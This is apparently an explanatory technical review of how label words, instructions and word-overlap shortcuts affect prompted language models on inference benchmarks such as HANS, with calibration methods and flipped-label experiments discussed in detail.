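| Symbols alone | 58.1 (≤ 0) | 62.4 (6.0) | 65.6 (1.6) | 69.9 (0.6) | 76.1 (0.5) |
| Instruction with symbols | 44.7 (≤ 0) | 63.1 (≤ 0) | 69.1 (0.2) | 74.5 (1.0) | – |

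With 16 demonstrations, the label words affected the gap far more than the instruction did. Deleting the instruction did not reduce the gap, which went from 23.1 to 28.8 points. That increase could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about five points with 500 items per label. Replacing the label words almost eliminated the gap, leaving 0.2 points with the instruction and 1.6 without it.

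A closed gap can still be a bad bargain. Splitting the 16-demonstration figures by label shows where the change came from:

| Prompt, 16 demonstrations | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction with Yes/No | 83.9% | 60.8% |
| Yes/No alone | 85.4% | 56.6% |
| Symbols alone | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Instruction with symbols | 69.2% | 69.0% |

With symbols alone, the model scored 4 points higher on the conflict cases than with the ordinary prompt, and 17.5 points lower on the entailed items. Some of that loss is harmless, because the model had been using the shortcut to get those answers right. But a model that had become confused about the task would show the same pattern. Selectivity fell from 0.45 to 0.31, so the answers followed the task less closely.

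The result at 32 demonstrations is more convincing. With the instruction in place, replacing "Yes" and "No" with symbols raised accuracy on the conflict cases from 59.3% to 74.0% and overall accuracy by two points, so the model did perform the task better.

The 44.7% score at four demonstrations is mostly due to a formatting problem. The prompt contains a yes-or-no question with "A4" as the expected answer, and Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT often answered "Yes" or "No" instead. A tester should count such replies separately because they provide little evidence about inference. Sun and colleagues attribute the missing score at 64 demonstrations to the limit on prompt length, although they do report a score at 64 for the same instruction with "Yes" and "No" as the answers.

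### Why "Yes" and "No" can identify the task

Sun and colleagues explain that the gap survives when the prompt no longer mentions inference because models can still identify the task from the label words. Instruction tuning rewrites inference datasets as questions, many of which have "yes" and "no" as answers. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, prompted models with a public collection of such templates, one of which ends "Yes, no, or maybe?". Few tasks other than inference and paraphrase have two short texts followed by "Yes" or "No", and in both of these tasks word overlap is associated with "Yes".

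Even the headings "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2" may indicate the task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 models, used nearly the same headings in its training format for one inference dataset and one paraphrase dataset. A prompt without an instruction therefore still contains weaker task cues.

A general bias toward answering "Yes" could explain most of ChatGPT's results more simply. It would produce a gap in both prompts that use "Yes" and "No" and none in the two that use symbols, which is the pattern at 16 demonstrations. Distinguishing this bias from an overlap shortcut would require low-overlap items, which HANS lacks.

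The longest prompts provide the best evidence against the simpler explanation, a fixed preference for "Yes". At 64 demonstrations, the gap was 2.4 points with "Yes" and "No" alone and 24.8 with the instruction added, whereas a fixed preference would have produced a similar gap in both. So the instruction does seem to help the shortcut persist when there are enough demonstrations to teach the task without it, though this rests on a single pair of runs.

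### Mixed prompts and mixed labels

The model needs many demonstrations to learn what the symbols mean. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for ways to restore some information about the task without bringing back the shortcut. Both of their methods start from the version with symbols alone.

Mixed prompts explain the symbols once, in the first demonstration. Adapted to the sentences from the opening example, a prompt would begin like this:

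```
If sentence 1 entails sentence 2, the answer is A4; otherwise it is B6.
Sentence 1: The judges supported the manager and the lawyers.
Sentence 2: The lawyers supported the manager.
Label: B6

Sentence 1: The judges supported the manager and the lawyers.
Sentence 2: The judges supported the manager.
Label: A4
```

With mixed labels, the entailed demonstrations carry different labels from the set "Yes", "True", "A4" and "7X", and the others carry labels from the set "No", "False", "B6" and "9Y". The prompt does not explain the labels, but the ordinary words are clues to what the symbols mean. Any answer from the right set counts as correct.

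Sun and colleagues tested both methods on HANS, on 300 balanced question pairs from PAWS, and on 1,000 film reviews from the sentiment dataset SST-2. Each review contained at least two words, such as "film" or "movie", that tend to occur with a particular label. For the reviews, the gap is the difference in accuracy between positive and negative ones. These are the results with eight demonstrations, again as accuracy and label gap:

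| Prompt | HANS | PAWS | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with ordinary label words | 72.9 (23.3) | 80.3 (15.3) | 89.5 (10.4) |
| Symbols alone | 59.1 (2.2) | 66.0 (≤ 0) | 88.6 (8.5) |
| Mixed prompts | 71.1 (1.4) | 85.2 (2.3) | 96.1 (0.9) |
| Mixed labels | 69.0 (≤ 0) | 76.3 (≤ 0) | 90.9 (≤ 0) |

Mixed prompts work better than mixed labels. They work with as few as four demonstrations, scoring 73.7% on HANS compared with 53.2% for mixed labels. The clearest gain is on PAWS, where accuracy with eight demonstrations rose from 72.7% to 84.0% on pairs that are not paraphrases and fell by less than two points on paraphrases. On HANS, the method mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Accuracy rose by 9 points on the conflict cases but fell by 13 on the entailed items.

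Mixed prompts describe the task in plain words, yet the gap stays small. A task description therefore does not by itself trigger the shortcut, at least when the answer is an unfamiliar symbol.

Variations on mixed labels support the same conclusion. The gap widened when Sun and colleagues used only ordinary words as labels, such as "Yes", "True" and "Entailment", and when they raised the share of demonstrations with such labels. Accuracy fell when they used only symbols.

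They also tried a more direct remedy. They extended the explanation in the mixed prompt with an instruction to consider the actual meaning and not to focus on word overlap. This did little to narrow the gap on HANS and lowered accuracy when there were few demonstrations. One possible reason is that the instruction is hard to follow, since entailment depends partly on the shared words.

The small gaps in these comparisons need some care, because Sun and colleagues averaged over several prompts and choices of symbol. A model might favour "A4" with one set of symbols and "B6" with another. The average gap would then be near zero even if every single run was lopsided. Anyone using symbolic labels as a diagnostic should swap the two symbols, run both versions and report them separately. (The same substitution can also be made during fine-tuning, where it is known as symbol tuning.)

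### Weak points in the inference

The claim that post-training creates the shortcut depends on a comparison with untuned models, which are a poor control. LLaMA-7B got 57% right, so it was barely doing the task. It may have learned during pretraining that overlap goes with entailment, but never used that association because it didn't recognise the task in the prompt. Post-training would then have exposed a shortcut the model had already learned.

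Low accuracy does not in itself prevent a gap, as Alpaca demonstrates. On a balanced test with accuracy $a$ of at least 50%, the gap can be anything up to

$$|G| \le 2\,(100-a)$$

in either direction. A missing gap at 57% is therefore a real finding about LLaMA's answers, but it doesn't reveal what LLaMA has learned. The comparison is also cleanest where it is least informative. Alpaca is LLaMA with instruction tuning added, so the two differ in little else, but Alpaca's answers had almost nothing to do with the items. ChatGPT is a later model than GPT-3 davinci and may differ from it in many ways.

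The gaps marked "≤ 0" could be far below zero. By the formula above, GPT-3's 63.0% is compatible with a reversed gap of up to 74 points, and T5's 69.5% with one of up to 61. With demonstrations, T5 scored exactly 50.0%, the same as a model that always answered "non-entailment", which would have a gap of −100. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would have shown the actual gaps.

T5 is also doubtful as an untuned control because it may already have been trained on labelled tasks. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* describes pretraining the final models on a mixture of ordinary text and labelled tasks. The documentation of T5X, a software library for these models, confirms that the pretraining data for the released versions included the benchmark collections GLUE and SuperGLUE, and GLUE includes MNLI. However, the name "XXL" belongs to a later version, T5 1.1. According to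 Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, that version was pretrained without labelled tasks and must be fine-tuned before it can be used on a task.

Sun and colleagues probably used the original version of T5, since they say they could query it directly in its original input format and it scored 69.5% without demonstrations. If so, T5 had already trained on the dataset from which BERT learned the overlap shortcut, yet it did not favour entailment on HANS. That would be evidence against the idea that labelled inference data are enough to produce the gap.

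Some of the improvement in long prompts may come from the demonstrations rather than from the missing label words. The demonstrations came from HANS, so each had complete word overlap and about half were not entailed. A prompt with 64 of them contains about 32 counterexamples to the shortcut, built from the same templates as the test items. These counterexamples can't explain the difference between prompts of the same length, but they may contribute to the improvement, so the ablation may work less well with demonstrations from an ordinary dataset.

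All the ablation runs used one model from 2023, and repeated runs of the same prompt did not agree closely. The prompt with the instruction, the labels "Yes" and "No", and 16 demonstrations gave a gap of 15.9 points in the comparison of models and 23.1 in the ablation. Such variation could explain the smaller differences in the table, but the drop to about one point with symbols is too large for it to explain.

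### A study that found almost no problem

Weber and colleagues found that spurious correlations were only a minor problem for prompted models, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' conclusion. They tested LLaMA and Alpaca in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, with five demonstrations per prompt. The demonstrations came either from an ordinary dataset, such as MNLI or the Quora question pairs, or from an adversarial one, such as HANS or PAWS. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same kinds of data.

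RoBERTa's score on the adversarial items depended heavily on its training data, but the prompted models did about equally well with either kind of demonstration. In an analysis of 364 results, the kind of demonstration had no significant effect (p = 0.72). The average difference would be about 0.3 points if the two groups were of equal size. Model size and instruction tuning had clear effects.

Weber and colleagues asked whether a model picks up a shortcut from its demonstrations, whereas Sun and colleagues found the shortcut in models given no demonstrations. The two results are compatible, because if a model already has a shortcut from training, replacing five demonstrations may well change nothing.

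Weber and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for each label, so their results would have hidden Alpaca-7B's 32-point gap and shown only that it scores near chance on HANS. They did find that prompted models kept more of their accuracy than RoBERTa on adversarial items, but the prompted models were less accurate on ordinary items to begin with. They also acknowledge that RoBERTa had thousands of training examples, compared with five for the prompted models.

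Their second experiment is a stronger challenge to the ablation. They ran the same models on ANLI, a dataset of human-written inference items that earlier models got wrong, in 1,536 combinations of model, instruction and demonstrations. Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%, and the wording of the instruction mattered most. Some instructions that worked equally well on average led to very different answers on individual items.

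Sun and colleagues' prompts with and without an instruction also differ in wording, layout and the order of the two sentences. A tester would need to try several wordings of each version to attribute a change in the gap to the missing task description. Replacing "Yes" with "A4" changes much less of the prompt, so this problem affects the label-word result less.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-way comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. Song and colleagues noted in 2024 that little research had examined shortcuts from instruction tuning, and later work has tested only parts of the claim.

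The study closest to a replication is Honda and Oka (2025), *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, which tested mixed prompts with GPT-4o on the three parts of ANLI, using eight demonstrations and a third symbol for neutral items. Accuracy was 70.1%, 57.9% and 57.8% with mixed prompts, compared with 70.7%, 61.1% and 61.6% with ordinary prompts. The method did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it.

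That is a fair warning against using mixed prompts as a general way to improve accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the shortcut, because Honda and Oka did not measure a label gap and ANLI does not isolate a single feature such as overlap. Their explanation of the symbols may also have misled the model. They told it that the neutral label meant the premise and hypothesis are "unrelated", whereas neutral hypotheses are often closely related to the premise but don't follow from it.

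Their other results show that newer models still have trouble with these datasets. With eight demonstrations from SNLI, GPT-4o scored 88.1% on HANS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.1%. If the samples were balanced, the gap could be at most 24 points for GPT-4o but as much as 54 for Gemini. On PAWS, GPT-4o scored 65.2% with demonstrations from the Quora pairs, where overlap is a good sign of a paraphrase. The older ChatGPT had scored 80.3% in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which used demonstrations from PAWS. The comparison is rough because the prompts and samples differ, but it adds to the suspicion that ChatGPT did well partly because of the choice of demonstrations.

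Honda and Oka's own remedy keeps the ordinary label words. Each demonstration contains an argument for every possible label, followed by the correct one, and the model argues for each label before it answers. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy to 85.4% on HANS and GPT-4o's to 70.9% on PAWS. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs from 83.7% to 78.9%, and on SNLI it cost nearly five times as much per item as a plain prompt. Without accuracy figures for each label, it is unclear whether the method weakens the shortcut or just makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

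*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) varies only the label words, on more recent models from the Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama families. It keeps the prompts the same, with twelve demonstrations each, and labels the classes with symbols such as "foo" and "bar", rare words, their natural names, or those names swapped. Natural names tripled the models' margin, to about 5 on a logarithmic scale, so label words still strongly influence newer models. But the tasks were simple, such as telling animals from food, and had no misleading surface feature, so the results don't show whether the words also trigger a shortcut.

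## Measuring and correcting a preference for particular label words

ChatGPT's label gap on HANS could come from an overlap shortcut or from a general preference for answering "Yes". A general label preference does not depend on the item, so a tester can measure it by leaving the item out.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of preference in GPT-3. Their prompt contained one negative and one positive film review, each with its label, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. A model with no preference would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

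Part of the preference comes from the demonstrations. A small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative when its prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one. The label words also matter. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it tended to favour label words that are common on the web.

### Correcting with an empty input

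Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on an empty input:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y \frac{p(y\mid x,C)}{p(y\mid \text{N/A},C)}.$$

Here $x$ is the item and $C$ is the rest of the prompt, including any demonstrations. (They write the division as multiplication by a diagonal matrix, $W=\mathrm{diag}(\hat p_{cf})^{-1}$, and average $\hat p_{cf}$ over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.) In this invented example, the correction changes the answer:

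| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the item | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability for the empty input | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First row divided by second | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The model favoured "Yes" for this item, but less strongly than it did when given no item, so the item counts as evidence for "No".

The correction is easier to analyse in log-odds. Let $s(x)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x)-\log p(\text{No}\mid x)$, which is positive when the model favours "Yes". The item has $s=0.41$ and the empty input has $s=1.10$. Contextual calibration subtracts the second value from the first, which gives −0.69, or odds of two to one for "No". It therefore only moves the threshold for answering "Yes" from 0 to 1.10.

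Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points, but it has worked less well on later models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and measured how much accuracy varied between the classes of each task. In instruction-tuned models, contextual calibration substantially increased this variation. An empty input helps only if it produces the same preference as real items do. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) used a plain grey picture as the empty input for classifying satellite images. The correction raised one model's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.9% but lowered three others' accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points.

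### How a task's vocabulary can favour a label

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a label preference that testing with an empty input does not reveal. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label strings of random words as "neutral" or "hate". The model had no preference when the words were random English, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words came from a collection of tweets for hate-speech detection, although the two classes are about equally common in that collection.

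This is a direct correlation between a task and a label. The random strings have no meaning as sentences, so the typical vocabulary of the task is enough to favour one answer. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and measure it as

$$\frac12\sum_y\left|P(y\mid x_{\text{English}})-P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})\right|,$$

which is 0.45 in this example if the English words give exactly even odds. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because random words from the tweets include abusive ones, and a person might also call the result hateful. But GPT-J labelled most of the real tweets as hateful too, whichever demonstrations it received, so the preference did cause errors.

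Domain-context calibration replaces the empty input with $M=20$ random strings $r_j$ from the task's own texts, each as long as an average item:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y \frac{p(y\mid x,C)}{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}p(y\mid r_j,C)}.$$

On three tweet-classification tasks with a large domain-label bias, GPT-J's average F1 score was 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with calibration using the domain words. Changing the label words to "X" and "Y" also removed the domain-label bias, but keeping "neutral" and "hate" and calibrating gave the best score. Across 24 datasets, domain-label bias was largest in detection tasks such as hate speech and smallest in inference tasks.

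Newer models still have strong preferences on some of these tasks. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared the average probability that models gave each label with that label's true frequency. The models, which included a commercial one and others based on Qwen3.5, had not been trained on the tasks. The total difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.03 for sorting customer requests, but 0.23 to 0.27 for hate speech and 0.17 to 0.38 for financial sentiment.

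The favoured label depends on the model. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that Flan-T5 labels too few texts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 label too many. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some recent models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A tester therefore can't assume that ChatGPT's apparent preference for "Yes" applies to another model.

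### Averaging over real items

Batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Batch Calibration*, uses $M$ real items and needs no labels for them. It subtracts each label's average log-probability:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\left[\log p(y\mid x,C)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y\mid x_i,C)\right].$$

About ten items were enough for a good estimate, and the average can be updated as more arrive. Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, using one demonstration per class. These are some of the accuracy figures:

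| Model and task | No correction | Empty input | Domain words | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Small, inference (MNLI) | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Small, question and sentence (QNLI) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Small, all 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| Large, all 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

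The empty input worked for single reviews but did badly on sentence pairs with the small model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model given "N/A" as both texts may predict entailment, meaning that the second text follows from the first. If so, the measured label preference also includes the effect of the overlap shortcut, since the two texts are identical. This explanation may be incomplete, because dividing by a probability that favours entailment should push the corrected answers away from it, yet Zhou and colleagues report a bias towards it. The drop in accuracy is reason enough to avoid empty inputs when testing an inference task.

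Batch calibration also has a weakness, because it assumes roughly equal classes. Suppose nine of ten items are positive, with log-odds between 1 and 3 and an average of 2, and the tenth is negative, with log-odds of −2. The model classifies all ten correctly. But the batch average is 1.6, so subtracting it changes the label of every positive item below 1.6 to negative.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this by averaging over a separate sample in which each label is correct equally often. About 100 labelled items gave stable results. All 12 open-weight models they tested had a moderate preference for "No" on yes-or-no questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised accuracy on reading-comprehension questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version improved only from 86.6% to 88.7%, so label preference accounted for much less of its error.

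Corrections rarely carry over to a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both accuracy and balance. By this measure, 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, as did 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt format. A tester running an ablation should therefore measure the preference again for each version of the prompt.

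### Long labels and label collapse

These formulas are simplest when each label word is a single token. The probability of a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with each added token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token label gets 0.25 and a three-token label gets 0.125. This could put "non-entailment" at a disadvantage against "entailment".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show that correcting for length alone creates a different problem. Taking the $n$-th root of the probability of an $n$-token label makes both labels in this example equal at 0.5. But it favours labels with a predictable ending, such as "Business & Finance", where the last word is almost certain after the first two tokens. Their method takes the root first and then divides by the same quantity for an empty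 input:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\frac{p(y\mid x,C)^{1/n_y}}{p(y\mid \varnothing,C)^{1/n_y}}.$$

With five demonstrations, the new method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score on eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5. It lowered the score on the two datasets with the fewest classes, from 83.8 to 78.0 on news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 on five-level film ratings. Contextual calibration without the root overcorrected, and the average fell to 15.4.

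Sometimes a preference is so strong that the text being classified hardly affects the answer. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied this in two ordinary language models and three diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The models classified sentences by sentiment or safety, with 20 pairs of label words and equal numbers of demonstrations for each class. With "circle" and "square" as labels and eight demonstrations in alternating order, all five models answered "circle" every time. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five.

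Label collapse matters for ablations with symbolic labels because a model may prefer some arbitrary words over others. Word frequency predicted the direction of collapse in only 7 of 14 cases, whereas the model's preference before any demonstrations predicted it in 33 of 45.

Guo and Yuan then applied the corrections to the label probabilities in 45 collapsed cases. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no usable information about the item once the average was removed, so a model can give balanced answers without doing the task.

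### Preferences in 59 model versions

A tester who sees only text answers can still detect a preference by offering options that are all acceptable. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 59 model versions this way, asking for a choice or a ranking among four labels 50 times per test. Choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. The share of uneven tests was 55% for arbitrary identifiers such as "ZK", 79% for labels that suggest an order, such as "A1", and 78% for familiar words.

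Such a test needs to vary the order of the options, because in a fixed order a preference for a label could look the same as a preference for a position. One version of Cohere's Command model chose "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times, whatever its label.

The number of uneven tests is weak evidence of how strong the preferences are, because Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model should always output its most probable answer, so even a slight preference can produce the same label 50 times. An uneven choice is also not an error when every option is acceptable.

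Another test changed the option labels on public reasoning questions to find out whether labels also affect answers that can be wrong. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on objective questions both before and after the change, but 11 of its answers were different. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed only four answers, so random variation probably explains some of the changes but not all.

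Satla and Nagaraj chose GPT-4o as an example after seeing the results. Relabelling changed 6.7 more answers per 100 than repetition did across 18 versions, and 11.8 more across ten others. Across another 13 versions, which they ran without specifying a temperature, it changed only 0.7 more. The groups contain different models, so the temperature setting may not explain the smaller difference.

### A pull that depends on the feature

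Calibration subtracts the same amount from every item's log-odds, while a shortcut adds to them only when its feature is present. A simple model of an inference task is

$$s(x)=e(x)+b+g\,f(x),$$

where positive values favour "entailment", $e$ is the evidence from doing the task, $b$ is the label preference, and $f$ is 1 for complete word overlap and 0 otherwise. The pull of the overlap is $g$. With the invented values $e=\pm1$, $b=0.4$ and $g=1.5$, the log-odds are:

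| Item | Before calibration | After subtracting $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailed | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| High overlap, not entailed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Low overlap, entailed | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Low overlap, not entailed | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The second row is the conflict case, and the model still gets it wrong after a perfect correction of its label preference.

Batch calibration on HANS alone can close the label gap there while leaving the shortcut in place on other data. Every HANS item has complete overlap, so the batch average is $b+g=1.9$, and subtracting it leaves 1 and −1, both on the correct side of zero. In ordinary data, perhaps one item in ten has complete overlap. If the task evidence averages out, the batch average is then 0.55, and subtracting it leaves the conflict case at 0.35, still on the wrong side of zero.

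A better use of the averages is to estimate $b$ and $g$ separately. The tester averages over equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed items with low overlap, then does the same for items with high overlap. The low-overlap average estimates $b$, and the difference between the two averages estimates $g$.

All of this requires token probabilities, which testers often can't get. It also requires a fixed list of labels, so calibration does not apply to free-form answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. But a tester can make the same comparison by counting answers. On a balanced set with label gap $G=a_f-a_c$, the share of "entailment" answers exceeds one half by

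$$\frac{a_f+(1-a_c)}{2}-\frac12=\frac{G}{2}.$$

ChatGPT's gap of 26.3 points on HANS without demonstrations means it answered "entailment" about 63% of the time. If it also did so on about 63% of low-overlap items, a label preference could account for the whole gap. If it did so on only 50% of them, word overlap would be the more likely cause. This comparison requires two sets of similar difficulty, because entailment may be harder to recognise when the sentences share few words.

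*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists surface features that may sway GPT-5.1 on inference items with three equally common labels. The model chose "entailment" for 39.4% of items with a shorter hypothesis and 39.5% of those with a speculative word such as "might". Each feature may influence the model's answers, but a constant preference for "entailment" would also produce two nearly identical figures. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the model chose "entailment" for items without each feature.

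## Testing whether the model follows a label's definition or its usual meaning

Calibration corrects a model's constant preference for one label. But a model may also output the label word that usually fits an item, even when the prompt has given that word a different meaning. Researchers can test for this by reassigning the label words while keeping the task and items the same. For example, the prompt might assign "negative" to favourable reviews, which would ordinarily be labelled "positive". Symbolic labels such as "A4" don't work for this test because they have no usual meaning to conflict with the prompt's definition.

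With two labels, every valid answer agrees with exactly one of the two mappings. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy with ordinary labels, and $u$ the share of answers that match the usual label after the switch. If the model applies the new mapping to a share $q$ of the items and does the task equally well throughout, then

$$u=(1-q)\,a+q\,(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a-u}{2a-1}.$$

An estimate near 0.5 is ambiguous because a model could produce it by applying each mapping half the time, by guessing, or by giving the same answer to every item in a balanced set.

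A prompt can introduce the new mapping in three ways:

| Version | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Flipped demonstrations | Favourable reviews labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones labelled "positive" |
| Explicit instruction | "If the review is favourable, answer 'negative'. If it is unfavourable, answer 'positive'." |
| Changed definition | "Negative: the reviewer recommends the film. Positive: the reviewer advises against it." |

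A model that follows a label's usual meaning is clearly wrong only when the prompt states the new mapping. A person who saw only demonstrations with flipped labels might reasonably suspect that someone had mixed them up.

### Flipped demonstrations and model size

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, in six two-label tasks that included sentiment, entailment and duplicate-question detection. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class. The models, all now superseded, came from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families. GPT-3 ranged from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters and PaLM from 8 to 540 billion.

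Jerry Wei and colleagues scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score close to zero. The small models' scores barely moved and often stayed above 50%, even when the labels in every demonstration were flipped. The score of text-davinci-002, a large InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula above, it applied the new mapping to about 84% of items. They concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

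Their evidence that scale matters is weaker than this contrast suggests. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell to the level of guessing but not below it, so they counted it among the "small" models. The claim is therefore partly circular, because a model's size class depended on its result. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. PaLM offers the cleanest comparison because its three versions differ only in size.

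Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two also tests the effect of instruction tuning directly. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing. Yet with "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B did 9.6 points better than PaLM-8B. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning a new mapping, but it had increased the model's reliance on the usual meaning of the words even more. This fits Sun and colleagues' suspicion that post-training ties label words to tasks, though that can't be true of all post-training, because text-davinci-002 was also post-trained.

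On an entailment task with "foo" and "bar" as labels and eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were close to guessing, and only PaLM-540B did clearly better. So if an ablation replaces "Yes" and "No" with symbols and the label gap closes in a small model, the reason may be that the model failed to learn the symbols.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the sharp distinction between large and small models. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted into the prompt. Models of various sizes partly learned the flipped labels and did better than guessing. But their answers remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the entropy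 of the answers by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Size therefore seemed to help on film reviews, but it did not help on news topics.

Kossen and colleagues also tried telling models about the switch, for instance by writing that negative means positive and positive means negative. This helped some models when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. They conclude that examples in the prompt can't fully overcome what a model learned in pretraining. That conclusion goes too far for models that accept longer prompts, because the plateau appeared at lengths the tested models could handle. In a three-label test on financial news, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model adopted flipped labels but needed many more demonstrations to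 do so than to adopt a persona.

When Kossen and colleagues put equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations in one prompt, the models tended to follow whichever kind came last. A test that mixes the two should therefore vary their order.

Even very small models respond to flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored them against the flipped labels. All seven scored higher with flipped demonstrations than with no demonstrations. But without demonstrations, a capable model starts far below chance. With two labels, a model that gets 90% of the usual labels right scores 10% against the flipped ones, so it could gain 40 points and still be only at chance.

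### A measure that is always zero

A later paper reaches a much stronger conclusion. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations, and concluded that models of this size "cannot flip their labels". The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. Krishna Kumar defines this rate as the probability that an answer matches both the correct label and the flipped label:

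$$P\big[\hat y=y^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y=\phi(y^*)\big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the usual correct label and $\phi$ is the flip. Both conditions can hold only if $y^*=\phi(y^*)$, but a flip always changes the label. The rate is therefore zero by definition for any model, including one that follows the new mapping perfectly or one that answers at random.

The paper's ordinary accuracy figures are more useful. After eight flipped demonstrations, 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers on the SST-2 film reviews matched the usual label and 52.6% matched the flipped one, which is about chance. With two labels, every answer satisfies one of the two mappings, although Krishna Kumar describes such outputs as satisfying neither. The next table gives the SST-2 results for all eight models. Its last column gives $q$, calculated from the formula with accuracy after eight correct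 demonstrations as $a$.

| Model | Accuracy, correct demonstrations | Usual label, flipped demonstrations | Flipped label, flipped demonstrations | Estimated $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 0.43 |
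| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0.11 |

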